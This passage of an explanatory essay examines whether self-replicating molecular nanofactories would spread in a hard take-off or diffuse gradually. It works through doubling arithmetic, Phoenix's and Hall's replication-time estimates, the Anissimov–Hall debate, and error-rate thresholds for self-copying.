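# Hard nano take-off: would self-replicating nanofactories spread exponentially?

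## What is a nanofactory, and why might it spread exponentially?

Molecular manufacturing, sometimes called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of making things by guiding molecules to chosen positions under computer control. A nanofactory is a machine that would do this on a useful scale, though nobody has built one. It is usually described as a box small enough to fit on a desk that would take in simple chemicals and electricity and produce finished objects. Its own parts would be of the same kind as the parts it makes, so it could make another nanofactory.

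The Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* traces the idea to a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who co-founded the institute, took up the question in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and later worked through the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Laboratory work is still far from producing a machine that builds machines. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* reports that researchers at CBN Nano Technologies have placed carbon fragments at chosen sites and bonded them by mechanical motion.

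If somebody built a nanofactory, the technology might spread in a hard take-off, going from the first working machine to worldwide use within weeks or months. It might instead diffuse gradually over years or decades, through successive generations of improving machines. People on both sides accept the arithmetic of doubling but disagree about whether real machines would actually keep doubling.

### From one fabricator to a factory

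A nanofactory would build by mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory* describes a cycle in which a tool carrying one or more atoms approaches the workpiece, the atoms bond to the surface, and the tool withdraws and recharges, repeating until the part is complete. This would probably happen in a very hard vacuum. The products would mostly be diamondoid, meaning diamond itself or stiff solids that resemble it, such as carbon nanotubes and silicon carbide. The feedstock, or raw material, would be natural gas, propane or acetylene, with traces of a few other elements. The machine would also need electrical power and cooling.

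A fabricator is a microscopic device that joins molecules into small parts. A single fabricator is too slow to make anything a person could hold. Chris Phoenix pointed out in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) that at a million atoms a second, it would take more than a billion years to make a gram of product. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so making it would take 5 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 1.6 billion years.

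Phoenix was research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the likely effects of molecular manufacturing. The 2003 design assumes that a working fabricator already exists and lays out a factory around it. In each product cycle, which Phoenix put at roughly three hours, every fabricator makes one block, a cube 200 nanometres on a side containing up to 1.4 billion atoms. Small robots then join eight blocks into one that is twice as wide, larger robots join eight of those, and so on. After nineteen rounds, the product is a cube about ten centimetres wide that weighs about 4 kg.

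The factory in this design gets its speed from having more than 10¹⁷ fabricators working at once. To finish a block in three hours, each has to place only about 130,000 atoms a second, well below the million in the example above.

Phoenix expected the factory to be able to build a copy of itself, even though it would measure about a metre by a metre by half a metre, some three hundred times the volume of the cube it produces. Most of that space is empty or holds coolant, and the solid parts weigh 10 kg or less. The copy would come out folded, in blocks totalling about 3.5 litres, and then open up to full size. Phoenix expected the whole process to take perhaps fifteen hours.

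### Thirty doublings

Mike Treder, executive director of the same center, thought the most important thing a nanofactory could make was another nanofactory. Treder (2006) suggested imagining a huge car plant that copies itself overnight, and then both plants copying themselves the next night.

If a machine takes a day to copy itself, and every copy starts copying as soon as it exists, the population has a doubling time of one day. Starting from one machine, there are 1,024 after ten days, just over a million after twenty, and about 1.07 billion after thirty, half of them made in the last day. A conventional plant that made one nanofactory a day would need almost three million years to make that many.

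Treder and Phoenix used this example. *Molecular Manufacturing*, an essay on a Dartmouth College site, repeats their comment that a month of daily doubling would supply every household in the world, and calls the case "probably quite extreme". A billion machines would reach only about half the world's households, but one more day of doubling would make up the difference.

The example assumes that every machine goes on copying for the whole month. Suppose instead that each owner makes one copy, for a neighbour, and then turns to making furniture. Only the newest machine is ever copying, so the population grows by one a day and reaches 31 after thirty days. If each owner makes two copies first, the total after thirty days is about 3.5 million. That is still exponential growth, but it yields three hundred times fewer machines than the textbook case. The key quantity is copies per lifetime, the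 average number of working copies that one machine makes before it fails. A population grows by copying only if this number exceeds one. At exactly one, new machines only replace those that wear out.

### Anissimov's argument

Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog *Accelerating Future*, turned the arithmetic into a forecast. The passage survives because J. Storrs Hall, who disagreed with it, quoted it in a post for the Foresight Institute. It comes apart into four premises and a conclusion:

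1. The first nanofactories work automatically. Anissimov credits them with "complete automation of manufacturing".
2. They can copy themselves, which is what he means by their "exponential qualities".
3. People want them, so much that "the first model may also be one of the most widely distributed".
4. Nobody imposes "serious restrictions on nanofactory self-replication".
5. Therefore "a near-exponential flood of nanofactories and nanoproducts will follow", starting from the first system to cross an "adoption tipping point".

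Anissimov expected the early machines to have limits. The same passage lists "their chemical inflexibility, possible cooling requirements, electricity consumption, limited initial design space". In a longer report, *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry*, Anissimov conceded that high power and feedstock requirements would leave the exponential explosion "rather delayed", but added that nobody would mass-produce a nanofactory with such requirements anyway. A machine therefore reaches the tipping point when it is cheap enough to run, and tolerant enough of impure feedstock, for large numbers of people to want a copy.

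Read that way, the argument holds even if many early prototypes are feeble, because exponential spread starts with the first model that is good enough. But the argument then no longer implies anything about when the spread starts. It could start with the tenth model, thirty years after the first. A hard take-off as defined above needs Anissimov's bolder claim, in the third premise, that the *first* model might be good enough.

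The argument also depends heavily on the definition of "nanofactory". In a later round of the exchange, which Hall again quoted for the Foresight Institute, Anissimov explained that he meant a "desktop, user-friendly system" that builds large products by placing individual atoms. If ease of use is part of the definition, the first premise is nearly true by definition, and the question becomes whether the early machines will count as nanofactories. Futurismic's *How will the earliest nanofactories emerge* quotes his separate argument that a nanofactory has too many moving parts for anyone to manage individually, so its basic operations are either "automated or they haven't been established yet". By the time a whole factory runs, he reasoned, its developers will have solved the hard problems on single assemblers. This is a reasonable argument about the machine's internal operations, but it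 doesn't establish that the machine will be easy to supply, cool and repair, or that anyone will have written designs worth building on it.

Hall named the scenario "hard nano-takeoff" and rejected it. Hall expected the first nanofactories to be expensive, unreliable laboratory machines that would probably break down before they could copy themselves, and thought a version that households could use would take decades more to develop. Hall's post, the Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating nanofactories* (2009), opened the exchange in April of that year, and the other posts appear to have followed it. Hall's view differs from the one on the Foresight Institute's own background page, which states that "given the proper legal environment" the first nanofactory could quickly lead to one in every home on the planet. This is Anissimov's conclusion with his fourth premise stated as a condition.

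### What the flood consists of

The phrase "a flood of nanofactories and nanoproducts" conflates three quantities that need not rise together: the number of nanofactories, the number of people who use one, and the output of goods.

The longer report by Anissimov covers all of them in two paragraphs. It takes the Phoenix design, doubles one machine until there are 200 million, allows a week for delivery, and concludes that half of American households could adopt nanofactories "in weeks". It then puts the output of the 200 million machines at 2.3 billion tonnes of product a year. The doubling is arithmetic about copying, but the adoption estimate counts only the time needed to make and ship the machines. It leaves out the time people would need to decide to own one, find somewhere to put it, and find something to make with it.

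The tonnage figure also assumes that every machine runs day and night all year. At 4 kg every three hours, two hundred million machines would then produce 2.3 billion tonnes a year. If their owners ran them for an hour a day, the total would be just under 100 million tonnes. Copying and production compete for machine time. A nanofactory that spends fifteen hours building a copy makes nothing else during that time, so nanofactories would make almost no goods during the steepest part of the doubling.

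A few nanofactories could serve many users or make a great many goods. One in a shop could serve a neighbourhood, as a print shop does. A company could also keep a million of them to itself and sell only what they make. Phoenix and Treder, in a text that Technokaksha (2010) reposted, observed that most products of molecular manufacturing would be unable to copy themselves or manufacture anything, so the goods would rarely add to the growth in nanofactories. Hall, writing for the Foresight Institute, pictured nanofactories as common as laser printers, built by large industrial plants and able to make "almost anything" except programmable equipment for mechanosynthesis. The number of users would then be enormous without anyone copying a nanofactory at home.

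### Nanofactories and gray goo

Exponential growth in nanotechnology usually brings to mind "gray goo", a scenario from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in which microscopic machines live free in the environment, take their energy and raw materials from it, and multiply across the globe. Like these machines, a nanofactory can copy itself, but it does so on command, from delivered feedstock, with power and cooling from outside. Closure is the engineering term for the share of its own parts, materials and upkeep that a machine can supply. Gray goo would need complete closure, whereas a nanofactory might make all of its own parts and still depend on a tank of acetylene and a wall socket. Each copy would need its own tank and socket.

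The terms can mislead, because writers describe the same desktop machine differently. Treder called the nanofactory's way of copying "guided replication" and explicitly denied that it was self-replication, while Anissimov and Hall wrote of self-replicating nanofactories. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) argued that systems that do not self-replicate are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. He was not ruling out exponential growth, as the paper he was defending, written with Phoenix, is titled "Safe Exponential Manufacturing".

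In the Foresight Institute's *replicating nanofactories redux*, Hall argued that worrying about gray goo made sense when the leading proposal was vats of bacteria-like assemblers, but that nanofactories are a better way to manufacture and remove "even the conceptual possibility" of such an accident. Hall wrote that an engineer could no more give an assembler the ability to survive outdoors by mistake than a mechanic could botch a repair and leave a car that feeds itself on tree sap. This argument is persuasive about accidents but does not cover deliberate misuse, since a general-purpose nanofactory builds what its program specifies. The Phoenix and Treder text on Technokaksha lists gray goo among the things somebody could program it to build. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that reviewed the field from outside, similarly said that such machines would need deliberate design and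 that it was highly uncertain whether anyone could make them at all.

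## How fast could a nanofactory copy itself?

The one-day doubling time in the household example was a round number. Calculating one requires knowing how much work it takes to build a machine and how fast the machine works. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* (1999), published ten years before the dispute with Anissimov, Hall reduced the problem to a ratio of the two.

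Suppose that building one machine takes *s* elementary operations, such as placing a single atom, and that the machine has *n* working units, each performing *a* operations per second. The generation time *g*, in which one machine builds another, is then

g = s / (n × a)

If one machine and all its descendants keep copying themselves every *g* seconds, there will be 2^(t/g) machines after *t* seconds. This formula applies to self-replicating machines of any size.

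Hall worked out two deliberately extreme cases. The simple machine is a single robot arm with a receiver for broadcast instructions, and contains about ten million atoms. The arm can take a million small steps a second and needs around 10,000 to place each atom, including those for discarding a spent tool and picking up a fresh one. It therefore places about 100 atoms a second and takes about 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours, to build a copy.

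One arm makes too little to see, so Hall asked how long the population would take to reach large-scale output, which he arbitrarily set at 10²⁰ atoms a second, or about two milligrams of carbon a second. That takes 10¹⁸ arms, which means sixty generations, or 69 days. Together the arms would weigh about 200 grams.

The complex machine consists of about a hundred molecular mills. A mill is an assembly line in which a conveyor carries parts past fixed stations that each perform one reaction. One mill makes gears, another shafts, another bearings, and general-purpose manipulators put the parts together. The system contains two trillion atoms, 200,000 times as many as the arm, but it places 10¹⁵ atoms a second, so it can copy itself in two milliseconds. It reaches large-scale output after seventeen generations, which take 34 milliseconds.

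### Why assembly lines grow faster than extra arms

A second arm makes the simple machine work twice as fast but also doubles the amount of machine to build, so *n* and *s* both double and the generation time stays at 28 hours. Likewise, a thousand arms would raise each machine's output without making the population grow any faster, which is why Hall saw no use for "raw parallelism" in a replicator.

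A specialised unit changes the ratio because it is simpler and faster than a general-purpose one. The arm spends nearly all of its 10,000 steps per atom on travelling, positioning and changing tools. A mill station keeps one tool in place while the belt does the moving, and Hall guessed that it would need only a tenth as many atoms as an arm. For every atom in its own structure, the arm places one atom in 100,000 seconds, while the mill system places 500 every second. The advantage lasts only while all the units are busy, because a mill that makes one kind of gear adds to *s* even when no gears are needed.

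The size of the mills' advantage over arms depends on inputs that nobody has measured. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle reran the comparison with a conveyor moving at five millimetres a second instead of Hall's ten metres, and an arm that takes two microseconds per atom instead of ten milliseconds. Under these assumptions, mills copy themselves in one second and arms in forty, so the gap is fortyfold rather than Hall's fifty-millionfold. They noted that with some of Drexler's figures the times are almost equal, at about three seconds for mills and five for arms.

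Mills are also inflexible. A factory built entirely from them can barely be reprogrammed to vary its building blocks. A new mill can't make a finished product until it has its companion mills, whereas a new arm can start on whatever job comes next. This speeds up growth, because if every part of a copy joins the work as soon as it exists, the population grows as e^(t/g) instead of 2^(t/g). Freitas and Merkle calculate that this makes the population 36% larger after one generation and 463 times as large after twenty.

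### Zeno's Factory

Somebody who has one arm and wants the mill system could set the arm to build it directly. At 100 atoms a second that would take more than 600 years. The better plan is to copy the arm for a while and then switch all the copies to the larger job. After *k* generations there are 2^k arms, so the total time, counted in generations, is

k + S / (s × 2^k)

where *S* is the size of the job. Each extra generation adds one to the first term and halves the second. The sum is smallest when the arms' combined size, s × 2^k, reaches 69% of the job (the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69). For the mill system, Hall found that this means 17 generations. The arms spend 472 hours multiplying to 131,072 and another 42 hours building, for a total of 21 and a half days. This is less than a third of the 69 days that the arms would need to reach large-scale output by copying alone.

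Hall then imagined a series of designs, each 5.8 times as complex as the one before and twice as fast to copy. By the 69% rule, each design should copy itself for two generations, and the resulting four machines should then together build one machine of the next design. Starting from the 28-hour arm, the first of these steps takes about 100 hours, the next 50, the next 25, and so on. However many designs there are, the total never exceeds 200 hours, or just over eight days. Hall gives the limit as "a week and a half", about fifty hours more than the sum of these steps. The name "Zeno's Factory" refers to the Greek philosopher's paradox about a runner who must always cover half of the remaining distance.

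A series of improving nanofactory designs would send output towards infinity at a fixed date if nothing limited it, whereas plain copying multiplies output by a fixed factor in each period. Hall described the growth curve from improving designs as "asymptotic to a vertical line" in the Foresight Institute's *Limited, expensive nanofactories*, a reply to Anissimov.

Hall expected the supply of materials, energy and instructions to stop the sequence not far beyond the 25th design. If each design has 5.8 times as many atoms as its predecessor, the 25th would weigh about 400 grams and copy itself in six milliseconds, so it would have to take in some 70 kg of raw material a second. This limit hardly affects the total time, since the first three steps account for 175 of the 200 hours.

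The supply of designs would run out much sooner. The second design would be needed at hour 100, the fifth by hour 188, and the next twenty within the following half-day. In practice, as Hall pointed out, somebody must finish the whole series before construction starts, so the programme would take about as long as the design work. If engineers needed six months to design and debug each of 24 successors, one after another, the programme would take twelve years, including about eight days of construction.

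This is how Hall could derive a faster growth curve than Anissimov's and still reject a hard take-off. In the same reply for the Foresight Institute, Hall guessed that once machines reached the complexity Anissimov had described, people would be "within a month" of replacing the Earth's entire infrastructure. The decades of work would come before that, while engineers produced the designs one by one, so nanofactories would be limited and expensive for nearly all the time they were in use.

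The model also casts doubt on a detail of Anissimov's scenario, the flood of copies of a single design. When a better design is available, building it uses the machines more efficiently than copying the old one. A long run of identical nanofactories would make sense only if design work had stalled or the owners wanted many machines more than fast ones.

### The timings in Phoenix's design

Phoenix chose programmable fabricators over molecular mills for the 2003 design. Each station in a mill performs only one operation, so a set of mills able to make every part of a factory might be very large and hard to design, and changing one part might mean changing the mills. Each fabricator is about the size of the block it makes, so the speed of the whole factory depends on how long one fabricator takes to make one block. The paper calls Phoenix's estimate of three hours "plausible, though not defensible".

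The estimate comes from Ralph Merkle's earlier proposal for a free-floating assembler, which would need 28 hours to place a billion atoms. Hall's arm has the same generation time, but Hall reached it from different assumptions. Pressure pulses sent through a fluid would drive Merkle's device and limit its speed. Merkle calculated that the internal mechanisms could run ten times faster, so Phoenix, who replaced the pulses with digital controls, divided the 28 hours by ten. A completely solid block contains 1.4 billion atoms and would take about four hours. Merkle also told Phoenix that a hundredfold increase in speed "should work if you're careful", which would cut the cycle to about fifteen minutes, but Phoenix thought this might be too aggressive.

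The other main input is the factory's mass. Phoenix allowed 7 kg for fabricators and computers, 1 kg for internal walls, 1 kg for the machinery that joins blocks, and about 0.4 kg for bracing and the outer shell, for a total of 9.4 kg. At 4 kg a cycle, the factory can make its own weight in two or three cycles. Phoenix added one more cycle to replace blocks that background radiation would spoil during construction. A copy therefore takes three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours.

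Phoenix gives a time of fifteen hours in the paper's overview, which conflicts with this. It matches the low end of another estimate in the same paper, that building a factory twice as big takes five or six cycles. Freitas and Merkle, summarising the design, say a copy takes twelve hours.

The design supports Hall's point about parallelism. A single fabricator can make its own bulk in one cycle, but a factory with more than 10¹⁷ of them needs three or four cycles. For each copy, the factory has to build the spares, which make up more than a third of its fabricators, and the computers, walls and cranes that so many fabricators need.

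Larger size can also slow copying. Freitas and Merkle report an analysis by Hall of factories in which every stage is a scale model of the next. Doubling the width of such a factory makes it eight times as heavy but raises its output only fourfold, so it takes twice as long to make its own weight. The copying time rises with the cube root of the mass, so a factory a thousand times heavier takes ten times as long. Phoenix's design largely avoids this slowdown because most of its mass is in the fabricators at the bottom of the hierarchy, and Phoenix assumed that moving blocks up through the nineteen stages would take only a few seconds.

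The blogger selenite0, who debated the design with Phoenix in 2004, calculated that putting the blocks together would take 23 minutes. That would add about 13% to a three-hour cycle. With Merkle's fifteen-minute cycle, putting the blocks together would take longer than making them, so a faster fabricator would no longer speed up the factory proportionately.

A more damaging objection concerns the support equipment. During the debate, Phoenix said the coolant would circulate through "a rather large cooling plant" and admitted not having calculated its mass. The copying estimate's 9.4 kg excludes that plant. selenite0 answered that a new factory is useless until it has its own power supply and cooling plant. Somebody has to build those too, and copying the nanofactory itself might take only a small fraction of the total time.

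### From one fabricator to the first factory

These timings are for a factory that already exists. To build the first factory from a single working fabricator, Phoenix proposed a sequence of about sixty devices, each roughly twice the size of the last. Twelve doublings at two cycles each make 4,096 fabricators. Three more cycles make a production module, a unit a few microns across with its own computer and several thousand fabricators. Another 44 doublings, at five cycles or more each, make the 1.8 × 10¹³ modules of the full-sized factory.

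This adds up to at least 247 cycles. Phoenix estimated 250 to 300, or about forty days at three hours a cycle, if every design works the first time. Most of the devices repeat the same stacking plan at a larger scale, so Phoenix expected few of them to need much new engineering. Phoenix also argued that a machine that takes hours to rebuild can go through many rounds of debugging quickly, more like software than an aircraft. The paper therefore disputes Kaehler's 1996 argument that the need to test each new product and technique would prevent molecular nanotechnology from causing a sudden disruption.

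Phoenix's plan relies on simulating the later devices before anybody can build them. Phoenix told selenite0 that the simulations would be good enough because designers could put bounds on the uncertainties and build in some slack. selenite0 objected that a simulation cannot reveal "unknown unknowns", which cause the worst trouble in any new technology. If each of the sixty devices needed a week of debugging, the forty-day sequence would take about fifteen months, and at a month each it would take more than five years. These delays would all come before the first factory exists, so they would postpone a take-off but not slow it once it began.

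### Comparisons with organisms and existing machines

Other designs have similar copying times. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, Drexler's 1992 design weighs about 1 kg and makes about 1 kg of product an hour, so it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all of its own parts. In *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, Freitas (2006) assumed a 10 kg machine that makes 1 kg an hour, so it would take ten hours to make its own weight. The agreement is weak evidence that these times are realistic, because the designers built on one another's work and none of them had a fabricator to measure.

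Living things provide an outside check. Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine actual or proposed self-replicating machines, and fitted the trend

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

with time in seconds and mass in kilograms. For a mass of 10 kg, the formula gives about a year. Phoenix's copying times are 600 to 1,000 times shorter. Freitas and Merkle thought it possible, even likely, that nanotechnology-based replicators would be at least ten to a hundred times more efficient than organisms of the same size. If that means ten to a hundred times faster, a 10 kg machine would copy itself in somewhere between five weeks and four days.

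However, a 10 kg animal may be the wrong comparison. Ten kilograms of bacteria double as fast as a single bacterium, as long as food reaches all of them. For something with the mass of one of Phoenix's fabricators, the same trend gives a copying time of about twenty minutes, so a fabricator that takes three hours is slow by biological standards, even though the factory around it is extremely fast. The right comparison depends on whether a nanofactory would grow more like a colony of microbes or more like a body, with plumbing and a skeleton.

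Real organisms cover the whole range. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a bacterium that doubles in under ten minutes, and duckweed, a floating plant that doubles its mass in under 48 hours, as signs of how fast industry might grow at its peak. *Fundamental Scaling Relationships in Additive Manufacturing* (2023) lists doubling times of 30 minutes for bacteria, 17 hours for a mammalian tumour and about 300 hours for bamboo. It attributes the slower growth of complex organisms partly to their need to build non-living structural material. Phoenix's fifteen hours is close to the tumour's doubling time, but a tumour grows inside a body that already supplies it with blood. A nanofactory must build walls, channels and a casing, so bamboo may be a fairer comparison.

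Conventional machinery is slower still. Freitas and Merkle put the replication time of a machine shop or industrial park at months to a year, and the 100-tonne lunar factory that NASA designed in the 1980s would have taken a year to copy itself. According to *The industrial explosion*, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. It tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots, using current physical technology and abundant AI labour, would take on the order of a year.

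### Two hundred million machines in eighteen days

The forecast of 200 million machines by Anissimov rests on the fifteen-hour figure from Phoenix's overview. Twenty-seven doublings give 134 million and twenty-eight give 268 million, so the target takes a little under 28 doublings. At fifteen hours each, 28 doublings take 420 hours, or 17.5 days, which Anissimov rounded to 18. The same 28 doublings take very different lengths of time under other assumptions:

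| Doubling time | Basis | Time for 28 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Drexler's 1992 design | 28 hours |
| 9 hours | Phoenix, three cycles per copy | 10.5 days |
| 15 hours | Anissimov's example | 17.5 days |
| 1 week | Illustration | about 6.5 months |
| 3 months | Illustration | 7 years |
| 1 year | Freitas and Merkle's trend for 10 kg | 28 years |

The total time is proportional to the doubling time but depends only weakly on the number of machines. Raising the target from 200 million to 800 million adds just two doublings. Building the first thousand machines in a conventional plant would save about ten doublings, which is six days in Anissimov's example and two and a half years if the doubling time is three months.

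Twenty-eight doublings fit into six months if each takes no more than about six and a half days, and into a year if each takes no more than thirteen. A hard take-off could therefore still happen if Anissimov's figure of fifteen hours were ten times too short. If it were a hundred times too short, the same growth would take almost five years, which is gradual diffusion.

The fifteen hours also covers only building the copy. If each new machine then needs six days of testing, delivery and connection before it can start work, and older machines keep copying in the meantime, the population doubles about every two and a half days and reaches 200 million in roughly ten weeks. If each installation also stops the parent machine from copying, perhaps because both depend on the same crew, the doubling time rises to 6.6 days and reaching 200 million takes about six months.

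## Would the first nanofactories be good enough to spread?

All of these doubling times hold only if a machine survives long enough to finish a copy and the copy works. Hall doubted both in the Foresight Institute post that opened the exchange with Anissimov, calling early nanofactories "cranky and experimental" and saying they would "be very lucky to replicate themselves before they break down".

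Hall imagined that such a machine might be biological, built from DNA, RNA and protein, or might work in diamondoid under high vacuum. It might also shape tungsten carbide with electric sparks, using carbon nanotubes as tools. In each case, scientists would have to take thousands of skilled steps to get it to build another machine, and it could work only in its own material. The spark machine, for example, could not make the nanotubes it used as tools.

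The skilled steps alone would rule out a hard take-off. Hall gave no timings, but suppose each copy takes 5,000 steps of five minutes each. That is 417 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work for one person. At 2,000 working hours a year, building 200 million machines would take about 42 million person-years. The machines could keep doubling only if the number of people trained to run them doubled too.

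Hall wrote that owning such a machine would be a lot like owning ENIAC in 1946. ENIAC was an early electronic computer that filled a room, and very few people could get anything useful out of it. Hall expected nanofactories to go through a series of generations over decades, as computers did, and warned that software people forget how hard it is to make physical things work. Hall estimated that computers had improved ten times as fast as industry in general.

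Hall also compared somebody who received an advanced nanofactory today to someone in 1946 with a modern supercomputer, no software, and only a panel of switches for entering programs in binary. Hall thought AI would shorten the work of writing product designs, but somebody would still have to do it. A shortage of designs would make a nanofactory less useful, but it wouldn't stop the machine from multiplying, because a nanofactory that has built one copy of itself already has the design it needs to build another.

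### Anissimov's reply

In the passage that Futurismic quotes, Anissimov compared a nanofactory's complexity to a Space Shuttle's. His argument about moving parts implies that an unreliable nanofactory is almost a contradiction, because a machine that complex runs automatically or not at all, and its developers will have met the hard problems earlier, on single assemblers. In Futurismic's account of the argument, the right comparison is therefore the microchip, a sealed unit that either works or doesn't, and which people use without knowing what happens inside.

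The point about automation is correct for any machine like Phoenix's. A scientist could not guide each step when more than 10¹⁷ fabricators are each placing about 130,000 atoms a second. Hall's thousands of skilled steps could still be needed for the work around the machine, such as purifying its feedstock, restoring its vacuum, clearing jams and connecting the new copy.

The microchip comparison supports Anissimov less than it seems to, because microchips don't copy themselves. They spread everywhere from a small number of very expensive plants.

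The claim that the hard problems would appear early is also doubtful, because some of them, such as damage from background radiation, get worse with size. Phoenix estimates that a single block of delicate machinery 200 nanometres wide has a 98% chance of surviving for a century, while a cube of the same machinery 5,000 nanometres wide, with no spare parts, has a 98% chance of failing within a year. A team working with single assemblers might never see a radiation failure, but a full-sized factory would have about ten billion in every product cycle.

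Feedstock purity is another example. Freitas and Merkle note that a larger assembler takes in more molecules, so the sites that bind the feedstock must make fewer mistakes per molecule. Beyond some size, the assembler would need a more complex intake that purifies the feedstock in several stages. Their own assembler design allows for discarding the whole device after a single error, which works only while errors are rare. As the device grows, a radiation-induced error becomes almost certain, so nearly every device would have to be discarded.

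Phoenix proposed to handle radiation damage by building in spare fabricators and letting the factory shut down the damaged ones. So Anissimov can say that engineers would have solved this problem too before a nanofactory ran. That is true, but it makes the "pre-nanofactory stage" much longer, because the stage now includes every machine that is larger than an assembler and too unreliable to count as a factory, and these are the machines Hall was describing.

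### Which machine counts as the first nanofactory?

Anissimov suspected that Hall was using "nanofactory" for "any nanomachine that makes another nanomachine", whereas Anissimov himself meant an advanced desktop system. In a later post for the Foresight Institute, Hall accepted that technical writers generally mean a desktop system, but predicted that the word would broaden, as "nanotechnology" had, until people used it for almost any desktop manufacturing machine.

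Hall expected nanofactories to develop from 3D printers. To a user, a nanofactory is a 3D printer that can make more kinds of things. Hall guessed that people would start calling the printers nanofactories once they could print nanoscale features, such as embedded circuits or surfaces that act as solar cells. Printers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and Hall saw no reason to expect a sudden jump.

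Once the definitions are separated, both forecasts could come true. The first machine to copy itself could be an unreliable laboratory device, and the first automatic desktop factory could still spread quickly. People still disagree about how much time would pass between the two. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *My Critique Of Drexler* that we can learn little about how fast anyone will build something by working out that physical law permits it, and that a wide range of intermediate capabilities lies along the way.

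Phoenix later described such a gap. The charity evaluator GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) records his view that, if hobbyists and academics developed the technology in the open, they would first make motors for nanoscale robots. These would let them build objects about a micron across and place billions of molecules a second, which would still be too slow to make anything large quickly. This stage might last five to ten years.

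Phoenix also said that exponential manufacturing would probably first require integrated nanoscale computers, materials that are strong and conductive enough, and assembly lines in place of robot arms. Phoenix's 2003 design had avoided assembly lines because they seemed too hard to design, so including them here puts Phoenix closer to Hall on the early machines.

If nanofactories were developed in secret, the first one the public heard about could already be a good one. Phoenix thought a secret government programme could develop the technology in as little as ten years, possibly without any warning. The unreliable early generations would then all exist inside one laboratory.

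### Copies per lifetime

The technical threshold for spreading by copying is one working copy per lifetime. Suppose a machine has a probability *P* of finishing a copy before it breaks beyond repair, and the same probability each time it starts another. It makes at least one copy with probability *P*, at least two with probability *P*², and so on. The average number of copies is therefore

P + P² + P³ + … = P / (1 − P)

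If some of the copies don't work, this figure has to be multiplied by the share that do.

Hall's machine would be "very lucky" to finish one copy. If that means a 10% chance, and the chance is the same for each further copy, the machine would make an average of 0.11 copies in its lifetime. With a 50% chance it would average one copy, just enough to replace itself if every copy works. The average rises to nine copies at 90% and ninety-nine at 99%.

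Copying would be useful even below the threshold. If each machine makes 0.9 copies on average, every machine that a conventional workshop builds leads to ten machines in total, including the original, its copies, their copies and so on. At 0.99 copies, the total is a hundred. Copying would therefore become steadily more valuable to a manufacturer as the machines improved, well before they could spread without the workshop.

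Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee fast growth either. At 1.1 copies per lifetime, a population needs about 200 generations to grow from one machine to 200 million, compared with 28 at two copies per lifetime. If a generation lasts a week, that is almost four years instead of about six and a half months. A hard take-off needs machines well above the threshold, so it matters how quickly they would get there from just below it.

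### Why the crossing could be abrupt

Phoenix argued that the move could be abrupt because the effect of an error depends on what it destroys. In one of Phoenix's cases, a machine makes 100-atom parts and gets 98% of them right, which is good enough because it can test the parts and throw away the bad ones. In the other case, an error destroys the tool that is doing the work. That tool must place 10,000 atoms to replace itself, so it must make fewer than one error in 10,000 placements.

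The same chemistry can pass the easier test and fail the harder one. If a machine makes about one error in 5,000 placements, it builds a 100-atom part correctly 98% of the time. If every error also destroys the tool, each tool makes an average of 49 good parts before it is lost. Replacing a tool takes 100 parts, so each one makes only about half of its replacement, and the laboratory runs out of tools.

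If the reliability of the parts rises to 99%, the tool makes 99 good parts, almost enough for one replacement. At 99.9%, it makes 999, enough for about ten. A small improvement in the share of good parts, from 98% to 99.9%, would therefore change the supply of tools from halving each generation to growing about tenfold.

Phoenix's 2003 paper applies similar reasoning to a whole assembler. Merkle's assembler makes two copies and then destroys itself to release them, so the population grows only if more than half the copies work. The assembler can't detect or correct its errors. A single mistake in its outer wall, a graphite sheet of 25 million atoms, could let in contaminants that ruin the work inside. Phoenix concluded that the error rate must be below one in 25 million placements, and probably close to one in a billion or lower.

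The table shows how sharp this threshold is. It assumes that the assembler contains half a billion atoms, Merkle's estimate, and that any misplaced atom is fatal. The second assumption is too strict, because some solid structural parts could tolerate an error.

| Error rate | Copies that work | Copies per lifetime | Population after 30 generations, from one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.7% | 0.01 | none |
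| 1 in 720 million | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 61% | 1.2 | about 330 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 95% | 1.9 | about 240 million |
| No errors | 100% | 2 | about 1.07 billion |

The assemblers die out almost immediately if they make one error in 100 million placements, but they multiply nearly as fast as perfect machines would if the rate is one in 10 billion.

So the crossing is abrupt with respect to the error rate, but not necessarily in time. If engineers halved the error rate every year, the hundredfold improvement would take between six and seven years. Phoenix's argument supports a sudden take-off only if a single advance could greatly lower the error rate.

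Error correction might be such an advance. Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who worked with Phoenix on nanofactory design, suggested this in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Productive Nanosystems and the 2009 Financial Meltdown*. For machines that assemble themselves from biological molecules, Toth-Fejel placed the tipping point at the first system complex enough to correct its own errors. Correction is easier for machines that place atoms with a moving tip, and their tipping point comes when engineers no longer have to redesign the tips for each faster or smaller generation. Toth-Fejel expected the growth to go unnoticed for a few weeks and then become overwhelming.

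The condition about redesign matters for Hall's forecast because, as long as each generation needs new engineering, progress is limited by how fast engineers work, however few errors the machines make.

### From adequate to excellent

In a 2003 paper, Phoenix went further and argued that an error rate adequate for self-copying would also be excellent for manufacturing. Phoenix reasoned that if an assembler can copy itself without correcting errors, its chemistry must already be very reliable. A fabricator adapted from it should then work reliably too, and so should other devices of similar complexity that use only tested components.

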